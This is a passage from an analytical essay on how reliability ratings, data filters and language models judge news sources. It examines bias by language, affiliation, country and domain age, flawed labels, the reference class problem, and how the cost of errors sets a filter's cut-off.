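The models may cite Swahili sources less often because they process Swahili less well, rather than because they rate those sources as less reliable. Either way, a Swahili newspaper is less likely to be cited. Translation quality does not seem to explain the result, since Ki and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between it and the preference for English. The gap was much smaller for Gemma 3 than for Aya 23, and today's best models are far more capable than any of the six models, so the gap may have narrowed.

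In a further test, models had to choose between a relevant document and an irrelevant one on a similar topic. They chose correctly less often when the irrelevant document was in English and the relevant one was not. But for questions in languages other than English, they often did best when the relevant document was in the same language as the question. A local Swahili paper may therefore be at a small disadvantage when its community searches in Swahili, and a larger one when an English speaker asks about a scandal that only that paper has reported.

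Filters on training data can remove a region's pages even when they are in English. Lucy and colleagues collected 10.3 million English-language websites with an "about" page and used those pages to infer where the owners were. One filter, meant only to check that a page was in English, was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from Eastern Asia as pages from Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed English with a translation, and on others the software wrongly classified foreign names and product names as another language. After the researchers allowed for topic and length, Asian pages still had the lowest scores on all the language filters.

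These filters select training data for language models; they don't rank sources in a search engine. The pages date from 2020 to 2023, and the study did not measure reliability. Three of the quality filters favoured news and media sites, so not every filter would disadvantage a newspaper.

Groups can also differ for reasons other than a faulty filter. *propella-1* (2026) compared web text in six European languages after the same processing and found different levels of quality and commercial content. It attributes the differences mainly to what people publish in each language, and warns that a single quality threshold may be too strict for some languages and too lenient for others.

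### Affiliation

Peer review allows cleaner experiments on institutional prestige, because researchers can show different reviewers the same paper under different names. In *Nobel and Novice* (2022), Huber and colleagues invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper written jointly by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior colleague. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the junior author's name. The study used one paper with an unusually famous author, so the effect of an ordinary university's name is probably much smaller.

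Language models show a similar but weaker preference. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, assess ten published papers under invented authors, randomly assigned to Harvard, Stanford or a less prestigious public university in Massachusetts or California. Papers from the less prestigious universities scored about 1% lower when the model acted as an editor and 0.6% lower when it acted as a reviewer. As a reviewer, it also recommended rejection more often for these papers, 7.2% of the time compared with 6.7%, although the evidence for that increase is weaker. All ten papers were good enough for a leading journal, so prestige might matter more for borderline work.

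*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 252 papers and found that all of them favoured higher-ranked universities, although most comparisons were ties. For accepted papers, GPT-4o mini rated the version from the higher-ranked university above the other 15.3% of the time, below it 6.2% of the time, and the same 78.5% of the time. A preference can also be too weak to change the final rating. One small model gave the same rating in 94% of comparisons, but the probabilities it assigned to each possible rating favoured the higher-ranked university 69% of the time.

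Country and wealth may explain part of that result. The lower-ranked universities included Lagos in Nigeria and Gondar in Ethiopia, and the higher-ranked ones included MIT. One generated review said that the Lagos affiliation "raises a flag for potential resource constraints". Howell and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing universities within the same American state and still found a small effect of prestige.

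They also accept that in real life an affiliation can carry information about an author's resources and track record. In their experiment it could not, because they had assigned it at random to identical papers. But a reader of a real paper may not be able to tell from the text whether somebody invented the data, just as a reader of the town paper's article may not be able to tell whether the laboratory really tested the water. An institution's name could be useful evidence about that, but experiments with identical texts cannot measure how useful.

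A model's assumptions about institutions can also be wrong. When Howell and colleagues asked another model to write CVs for their invented authors, it gave tenure (a permanent post) far more often to those at the prestigious universities. Tenure is actually more common at less research-intensive institutions.

For a news story, the outlet's name is the equivalent of affiliation. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models pairs of news stories with the same meaning but different outlets' names. The larger models had strong preferences and tended to favour the same outlets. In a second test with real articles about 3,855 events, swapping the outlets' names changed which articles the models chose. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little to help.

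Khan and colleagues also found that models often gave different weight to "K years old" and "established in year Y", although both describe the same fact about an outlet's age. A designer who gives a language model a domain's age therefore can't assume that the model will use it sensibly.

A model may judge an unknown outlet by its size. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 models on invented newspapers, which the models could not know anything about. When two papers gave conflicting facts, all the models tended to favour the one with the higher circulation. Most also slightly favoured a paper from the same place as the subject of the story, which would help a town paper reporting on a local water scandal. The models were given no reason to think that either version was more accurate, so the results show which papers the models prefer, not whether larger papers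 are more often right.

### Which countries the rating lists cover

A system can learn from similar sources only if somebody has rated them. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* combine dozens of lists and cover 24,118 domains in more than 100 countries. But most of the lists of rated sites it names come from Europe or the United States, including several from Italy and France. Many of those countries could therefore have only a handful of rated sites.

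Some lists also contain only bad sites, such as Wikipedia's list of fake news websites in the Philippines. If the other lists included few reliable Philippine outlets, a classifier trained on all of them would tend to rate Philippine sites as unreliable. Suppose that a country has 1,000 outlets, 100 of them unreliable, and that foreign raters know only 20, including 15 unreliable ones whose hoaxes spread abroad. Of the outlets they rated, 75% would be unreliable, compared with 10% of all outlets in the country.

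Affiliation directly affects these scores. Science Feedback gives the maximum score to every university in the Shanghai ranking because it assumes that leading universities publish credible information. A classifier trained on the scores will rate prestigious institutions as reliable partly because Science Feedback assumed they were.

Gaps in the ratings can also spread to other lists. Science Feedback used the consensus scores to train the link-based model behind SCENT, which predicts ratings for more than 700,000 domains. For a country with few rated sites, those predictions depend mostly on patterns the model learned from sites in other countries.

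Media Bias/Fact Check had reviewed 10,808 sources by July 2026, of which 9,850 were still active. It does not break down its published totals by country or language. It finds sources through its own research and user suggestions, and says users suggest right-leaning sites more often. Suggestions could also favour some countries, and an English-language service probably receives fewer suggestions for newspapers in Bengali or Swahili. NewsGuard started in the United States and expanded mainly to western Europe, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

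Missing ratings do not have to lower a site's score. A system could give unrated countries a neutral starting value or the average for all countries. But it would have little basis for deciding which features matter there, and it might apply a domain-age cutoff learned from countries with a much older online press.

### When a proxy still predicts

Defenders of metadata can reply that a proxy for wealth may still be useful. Publishers with little money may make more mistakes because they can't pay for fact-checking, and cheap hosting would then be a clue to unreliability.

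The difficulty is that a feature can look predictive without helping to judge any individual site. Suppose that two countries have 1,000 sites each, and that domain age has nothing to do with reliability in either:

| | First country | Second country | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all sites that are unreliable | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| Reliable sites on young domains | 180 of 900 (20%) | 300 of 600 (50%) | 480 of 1,500 (32%) |
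| Unreliable sites on young domains | 20 of 100 (20%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 220 of 500 (44%) |

In the combined data, a young domain raises the chance that a site is unreliable from 25% to 31% (220 out of 700), but within each country it makes no difference. Domain age predicts unreliability only because young domains are more common in the second country, so the designer might as well use the country itself. Using the country would at least be open, as MBFC's deduction for low press freedom is, and critics could ask whether the second country's 40% rate came from a fair sample or from a list of known hoaxers.

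To show that domain age adds information, a designer would have to find that it predicts reliability among sites from the same country, in the same language and with similar budgets. Adding domain age to a model that already uses these features should also reduce its errors on new sites. The reliability ratings need to come from people who can read the sites' language and have not seen the metadata.

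The Brazilian study by de Mendonça and colleagues comes closest to this for news, because it compared sites within a single country and found older domains among the reliable ones. Wealth might still explain the result, since members of a national newspaper association are probably older and richer than most publishers.

A good test would also need many more ratings than most countries have. If 60 out of 100 unreliable sites in a country had young domains, the true share could plausibly be from about 50% to 70%. If half of the country's reliable sites also had young domains, that sample would barely be enough to tell whether domain age was a useful feature.

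## Whether learning the weights from data removes the designer's judgment

With enough ratings, a designer doesn't have to decide how much a domain's age should count. MBFC chose to award a point for ten years in existence, but a program can compare thousands of rated sites and work out how much weight to give each feature. It gives older sites credit only if they turn out to be more reliable. This is meant to keep the designer's opinions out of the score.

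Learned weights can do much better than weights chosen by hand. At the Dutch registry, they caught more than five times as many malicious registrations as rules set by experts. Learning from data can also override a designer's preference. Domain age was the main example Hounsel and colleagues gave, but it ranked low in their own classifier.

When a program learns the weights from data, somebody still has to label the sites it learns from, choose which sites to compare and decide how high a probability justifies blocking one.

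### How a rating becomes a label

Science Feedback has published an appendix on how it converted its many lists into one scale from 0 to 1. One list came from Courrier International, a French weekly that translates articles from foreign newspapers and describes each paper in a few sentences. An analyst read the descriptions and turned them into numbers:

| Description | Score |
|---|---|
| Outstanding, such as "newspaper of record" | 1 |
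| Nothing about credibility either way | 0.75 |
| A clear political alignment, with no doubts about reliability | 0.6 |
| Circulation "more impressive than its quality" (Bild, Germany) | 0.5 |
| Extreme nationalism and regular anti-Semitic remarks (Gazeta Polska, Poland) | 0.2 |

The analyst had a reason to give the weekly 0.75, since it mostly translates reliable papers. But the analyst also gave full marks for the phrase "newspaper of record", a status that usually takes a paper decades to reach. A classifier trained on these scores could find that older papers are more reliable partly because of that scoring choice.

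This list covers only 365 of the 24,118 domains, so its effect is small. A ranking of research centres matters more, because Science Feedback gave the maximum score to all 6,246 domains in it, about a quarter of the collection. A program that learns what reliable sites look like from this collection will partly learn what research institutes look like. Science Feedback also gave the maximum score to outlets that at least half of the people in a survey trusted and fewer than a quarter distrusted. This criterion measures public trust, which a new outlet has had no time to earn.

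Science Feedback scored another 1,571 domains from individual articles that fact-checkers had examined, which is closer to using a track record. In two of the collections it used, an article rated false adds 2 points to the site's total and an article rated true subtracts 2. Science Feedback then divides the total by the site's monthly traffic, because popular sites publish more and attract more checks. A site with five fact-checked articles, all rated false, has 10 points. It scores 0 if it has a million visitors a month (10 points per million), but 1 if it has 250 million (0.04 points per million). The correction is reasonable for a site like the BBC, but it also lets a site that publishes false stories score higher because its audience is large.

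De Mendonça and colleagues define a website's reliability by the correctness of its content, but they labelled sites without checking any. They counted a site as reliable if it belonged to Brazil's national newspaper association, which exists to promote newspapers' interests. Their classifier's accuracy of more than 75% therefore measures how well it separates association members from sites that cited outlets named in a congressional inquiry. An accurate local paper that had never joined could not have been labelled reliable.

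A biased label can create a pattern where there is none. Suppose that domain age has nothing to do with reliability, but raters are suspicious of new sites and wrongly label a quarter of the reliable ones as unreliable:

| | New domain | Older domain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unreliable | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Truly reliable | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Labelled unreliable | 65 | 80 | 145 |
| Labelled reliable | 135 | 720 | 855 |

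New domains make up 20% of both the truly unreliable sites and the reliable ones, so the real likelihood ratio is 1. But they make up 45% of the sites labelled unreliable and 16% of those labelled reliable, a ratio of about 2.8. A classifier trained on these labels would count a new domain as evidence of unreliability. A test would not reveal the mistake if the same raters had labelled the test sites, because matching their suspicion of new domains would raise the classifier's score.

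### Where researchers draw the line

Researchers often group ratings into two or three categories, but they choose different cutoffs. NewsGuard calls sites that score below 60 unreliable. *MurkySky* (2025), which tracks news on the social network Bluesky, and *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* both use that cutoff. *A longitudinal analysis of misinformation, polarization and toxicity on Bluesky* (2025) instead classifies sites as low-credibility only if they score 30 or below, and classifies those above 60 as mainstream.

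Fox News had a NewsGuard score of 57 in data from 2022, which would make it unreliable under the first rule and put it in neither group under the second. *SemCAFE* (2025), which trains a classifier to assess web sources, lists Fox News as an example of a reliable source. Programs trained on these different labels would learn different things from the same outlet.

Studies that use MBFC's ratings also group them differently. *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (2025) counts sites that MBFC calls "mostly factual" as reliable and puts "mixed" sites in a separate group. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) instead uses MBFC's credibility levels and merges "medium" with "low". In MBFC's worked example, the Bangkok Post is rated medium only because it loses a point for Thailand's press freedom. With medium and low merged, that one point would move the newspaper from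 high credibility to low.

Raters also disagree about what to measure. *Reliability Criteria for News Websites* (2024) asked experts and ordinary readers to think aloud as they judged sites, and found that they used eleven criteria. NewsGuard's list covered seven of them, more than any other list in the comparison. Ownership, advertising and reputation each appeared in only one or two other lists.

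### What agreement between raters proves

Defenders of these labels can reply that independent raters mostly agree. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings, including those of NewsGuard, MBFC and a panel of eight professional fact-checkers. Pairwise correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Lin and colleagues then merged five of the sets into one score for each of 11,520 domains, leaving out NewsGuard's because of its licence. Kondrup and colleagues later tested their link-based models against ratings from this collection.

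This is good evidence that the labels don't just reflect one rater's opinion. It is most convincing at the extremes, where Reuters gets a merged score of 1.00 and Natural News gets 0.00. But a list that contains both sites can produce a high correlation even if the raters disagree about the sites in between. Common Dreams, an American progressive site, scores 0.75 with MBFC, 0.60 with the rating company Ad Fontes Media and 0.03 with the fact-checkers.

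Some of the sets also depend on one another. The Iffy index, one of the six, lists sites that MBFC rates as having low credibility. Science Feedback averages MBFC's ratings with those of Lin and colleagues, which already include both MBFC and Iffy, so MBFC's rating of a site can count several times.

The evidence is most limited for obscure sites. The fact-checkers rated only 60 domains, so Lin and colleagues used a program to predict the ratings they would have given the others. Lin and colleagues tried several settings and kept the version in which the raters agreed most. The merged scores may therefore overstate how much the raters agree, but the correlations above are unaffected because they use only real ratings.

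Raters can also agree on how to rank sites without agreeing on how many are bad. 80% of the fact-checkers' domains fall below a cut-off of 0.60, but only 29% of Ad Fontes Media's do. Much of that gap comes from the choice of sites, since 40 of the fact-checkers' 60 were hyperpartisan or fake. A researcher who applied NewsGuard's cut-off to another list would still get a very different count.

Most importantly, merging ratings cannot remove a mistake that all the raters make. If every rater in the earlier example had been suspicious of new domains, they would have agreed closely and still been wrong about 45 reliable sites. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that biases shared by all the sources will remain in their scores.

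Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research*, take this objection much further. *Tracking the Takes* justifies its use of MBFC partly by the site's close agreement with NewsGuard. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues think researchers take MBFC's ratings to be accurate because the ratings match what most people in their field already believe. They call the ratings the opinions of a single person, whereas Lin and colleagues describe a team of researchers and journalists.

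Their criticisms of the method are fairly strong. One tenth of MBFC's factual score measures one-sidedness, which is hard to distinguish from the political bias that MBFC rates separately. MBFC also groups its scores into bands of unequal width without explaining why. Their political argument is weaker. They point out that MBFC puts 12 of 13 countries that have strained relations with the United States in its "total oppression" band. But the 12 include North Korea, Eritrea and Iran, whose governments do suppress the press, so the pattern alone is not evidence of bias.

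### One site in several groups

Even with perfect labels, an estimate depends on the group that a site is compared with. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class. A single case belongs to many classes, and each can give it a different probability. Suppose that the records for the town paper look like this:

| Group | Share of sites that are unreliable |
|---|---|
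| All unknown sites | 10% |
| New domains | 25% |
| Sites in the paper's language | 5% |
| Customers of the paper's host | 40% |

All four figures can be correct at once, even though the paper's language makes it look safer than average and its host makes it look four times as risky as average.

Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. The narrowest class here contains new domains in that language on that host. Suppose raters have examined three such sites and found one unreliable. The estimate would be 33%, but with so few sites the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 90%. The designer would have to widen the class by dropping the age, the language or the host, and each choice could give a different estimate.

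A learning program needs a rule for combining the groups instead of choosing one. One simple method multiplies the likelihood ratios, which are 3 for the new domain, about 0.47 for the language and 6 for the host. The result is 49%, higher than any figure in the table. But new domains and cheap hosts tend to occur together, so this method probably counts some of the evidence twice. A decision tree avoids that problem, but its designer has to decide how small a group may get.

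The designer can settle some of this with data by trying several methods and keeping the one that makes the fewest errors on sites the program has not seen. This is better than choosing by instinct, but the result depends on which sites the designer collected. *CRED-1* contains 2,672 domains, nearly all from two lists of problematic news sites. The domains' median age is 14 years, and Google's Safe Browsing service flagged only two of them for malware or phishing. A designer would find new domains highly suspicious if the "unreliable" sites came from phishing blocklists, but not if they came from *CRED-1*.

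The 14 years may overstate the difference. One of the two lists dates from 2016, so any of its domains that stayed registered were about ten years old when the dataset appeared in 2026. The dataset also contains only eight reliable sites, too few for a comparison.

In a 2007 paper, *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the problem affects people who treat probabilities as degrees of belief as well as those who treat them as frequencies. The exceptions are theories that place so few limits on belief that they give no guidance. Hájek's answer is to treat conditional probabilities as basic. A rating system could therefore publish "25%, given a new domain" instead of just "25%". Readers would then know what the estimate was based on, but they would still have to decide which condition matters.

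### How the cost of errors sets the cut-off

A filter also needs a cut-off, the probability at which it blocks a site. This depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let F be the harm of blocking a reliable site and M the harm of showing an unreliable one. If a site has a probability p of being unreliable, the expected harm is (1 − p)·F if the filter blocks it and p·M if it does not. Blocking is therefore better when:

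p > F / (F + M)

Only the ratio between F and M matters. In the thousand-site example, the 240 new domains each have a 25% chance of being unreliable and the older ones about 5%:

| Harm of showing an unreliable site, compared with blocking a reliable one | Cut-off | Sites blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nine times as bad | 10% | 240 |
| Four times as bad | 20% | 240 |
| Twice as bad | 33% | 0 |
| Equally bad | 50% | 0 |

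Two designers could agree on all the data and still disagree about which sites to block. A designer who considers showing an unreliable site four times as bad as blocking a reliable one would block 180 reliable sites to stop 60 unreliable ones. A designer who considers it only twice as bad would block nothing.

A designer who never considers how bad each error is still chooses a cut-off. Many classification programs use 50% by default, which treats showing an unreliable site as equally bad as blocking a reliable one. This changes if the designer trained the program on equal numbers of reliable and unreliable sites. A new domain with a 25% chance of being unreliable in real use has a 75% chance in the balanced collection, so the filter blocks it. Unless the designer corrects for this, the 50% cut-off works like a 10% cut-off in real use. The filter then treats showing an unreliable site as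 nine times as bad as blocking a reliable one, a ratio nobody chose.

Some organisations are more open about how many false alarms they accept. Bosteels of DNS Belgium called 200 identity requests to prevent 20 malicious registrations a good trade-off, which implies accepting nine unnecessary requests for each registration stopped. That seems reasonable for a request that an honest buyer can answer, but it would do a lot of harm if the 180 honest buyers lost their domains.

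Data can help with parts of the calculation, such as how many readers a paper loses when its ranking falls. But showing a false story about the water mostly harms readers, while hiding a true one mostly harms the reporters and the town. How to weigh these harms is a moral question, and the answer can differ between a false cancer cure and a wrong football score.

### Language models and weights that nobody chose

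Language models are the least hand-designed of these systems, because their developers do not normally set a weight for an outlet's age or audience. The models learn their associations from their training text. Three studies from 2026 measured those associations.

In one test, Khan and colleagues showed twelve models only a source's credentials, not its name. The models consistently gave more weight to journals with a higher H5-index, a measure of how often researchers cite a journal's recent papers. Other credentials produced less consistent results. When asked to rank outlets directly, GPT-4.1 Mini tended to favour those with fewer followers, but when choosing between articles, it gave more weight to higher follower counts. Asking a model which features matter is therefore a poor way to find out. The models also gave an outlet's age different weight depending on how it was worded, which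 no sensible designer would have intended.

Developers can affect these preferences without choosing them. Khan and colleagues compared a Llama model with one that the Chinese company DeepSeek had built from the same base through different further training, and found markedly different preferences.

Schuster and colleagues gave 13 models two tables that disagreed about one fact, such as where an invented company had its headquarters, and attributed each table to a different invented source. Eleven models favoured government agencies and newspapers over named individuals and social media users. In the overall ranking across all the models, government came first and newspapers second. All the models also tended to favour newspapers with a higher circulation and social media accounts with more followers.

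If a public agency reported that the town's water had passed its tests and the town paper reported that it had failed, models with these preferences would tend to favor the agency's report. That would often be sensible, but not if the agency were hiding the problem. The experiment used neutral facts rather than accusations, so its results may not predict how a model would handle reports of a scandal.

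The ranking was also easy to reverse. When the researchers printed a social media user's table twice, all the models favoured it over the government's, although the repetition added no evidence. Instructing the models in the prompt to ignore repetition reduced the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking. Retraining one small model worked better, cutting the effect by up to 79%.

Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, tested seven models that can read images. They made screenshots of news articles, changed only the outlet's name at the top, and asked the models whether the outlet was a credible news source. With the New York Times at the top, their main model favoured "yes" over "no" by more than 99 to 1, and with the National Enquirer it favoured "no" by about the same margin. Its ranking of the eight outlets was close to MBFC's (correlation 0.88), though eight outlets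 are too few to measure the correlation precisely.

They then wrote two versions of each article with the same facts. One cited named people and public records, and the other relied on anonymous sources and sensational wording. The outlet's name affected the main model's answer about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the sourcing did. The probability of "yes" was 83% for a poorly sourced article from a respected outlet and 27% for a well-sourced one from a tabloid. The name had a larger effect than the sourcing in five of the seven models.

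Some deference to a good outlet is reasonable, especially since the question was about the source. But the model could tell the two versions apart. When Liao and Cao asked it whether the article cited specific sources, the outlet's name barely changed its answer.

The three studies differ in how much they reveal about unknown sources:

| Study | Sources tested | Unknown to the model? |
|---|---|---|
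| Schuster and colleagues | Invented agencies, newspapers, people and accounts | Yes |
| Khan and colleagues | Mostly famous outlets, journals and shops | Only where the name was hidden, or for small Amazon sellers |
| Liao and Cao | Fifteen well-known outlets | Only in controls with a generic or invented name |

In one of Liao and Cao's controls, a generic name got a 68% probability of "yes" in the layout of a serious newspaper and 50% in the layout of a tabloid. This 18-point difference is much smaller than the effect of a famous name, but an unknown newspaper has no famous name, so its page design may matter more.

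Ratings of a real, obscure site seem similarly arbitrary. Llama 3.3 rated gooddaytemple.com low because it found no track record. Eldifrawi and colleagues report that another model, Gemma 3, rated the same site medium, and its output mentioned a published address, a list of board members and entries in two charity directories. Nobody had told Llama to penalize a missing record or Gemma to reward disclosure.

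### What a designer could make neutral

*CRED-1* publishes its weights, so anyone can see that its designers chose the 0.05 weight for domain age rather than learning it from data. The five weights also add up to 0.90 instead of 1, which looks like a mistake. MBFC publishes its points too, but Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues found that its data service provides only the final bands, so outsiders can't recalculate a rating. Publishing a choice lets critics find it and argue about it, though it doesn't make the choice neutral. It also helps operators who want to evade the system, especially when the features are easy to fake.

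A better test would compare the scores with the accuracy of claims checked later, rather than with raters' opinions of outlets. Science Feedback's link-based model has an average error of 0.11, but this measures how closely it matches ratings the researchers had held back, not how often the sites were right. A designer could record every site's score, draw a random sample of the claims those sites publish over the next six months, and give them to checkers who see neither the score nor the site's name. If new domains had no more errors than older ones, the designer would have to drop the penalty for new domains, whatever raters thought of them.

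Existing fact-checks are too few to compare the error rates of new and older outlets. Only 67 of the 2,672 domains in *CRED-1* had any fact-checks in Google's database. Checking ten claims from each of 100 new outlets and 100 older ones would take about 1,000 hours, at half an hour per claim. That sample should be large enough to distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 10%, unless the errors were concentrated in a few outlets. Someone would still have to decide which claims to include and whether a misleading headline counts as an error.

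Users could also set the cut-off themselves. An investigative reporter looking for leads might hide only sites with at least a 90% chance of being unreliable, while a school might set the cut-off at 10%. This would move the judgment about the harm from mistakes closer to the people who suffer it, although the publisher of a hidden site would have no say. Many users would probably keep the default, so the designer would still determine what most people see.

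With language models, a setting written into the prompt may not be enough. In a shopping test, Khan and colleagues told a model to put price first, and it chose the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48%. But telling models not to favour any news source had little effect, and sometimes strengthened the existing preference. Liao and Cao had more success with one model, where a prompt to judge only the evidence and ignore the outlet cut the gap between respected outlets and tabloids by 89%. The results may differ because of the wording, the models or the task. Removing the outlet's name before the model reads the article would be more dependable, but the model would also lose any information the name carries about the outlet's record.

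None of these measures can settle what "unreliable" should mean. An outlet may print only true stories but choose them all to favour one party. MBFC's factual score would penalise some of that selection, while a test of individual claims would find no errors. More data would make the estimate more precise under either definition, but the designer would still have to choose between them.
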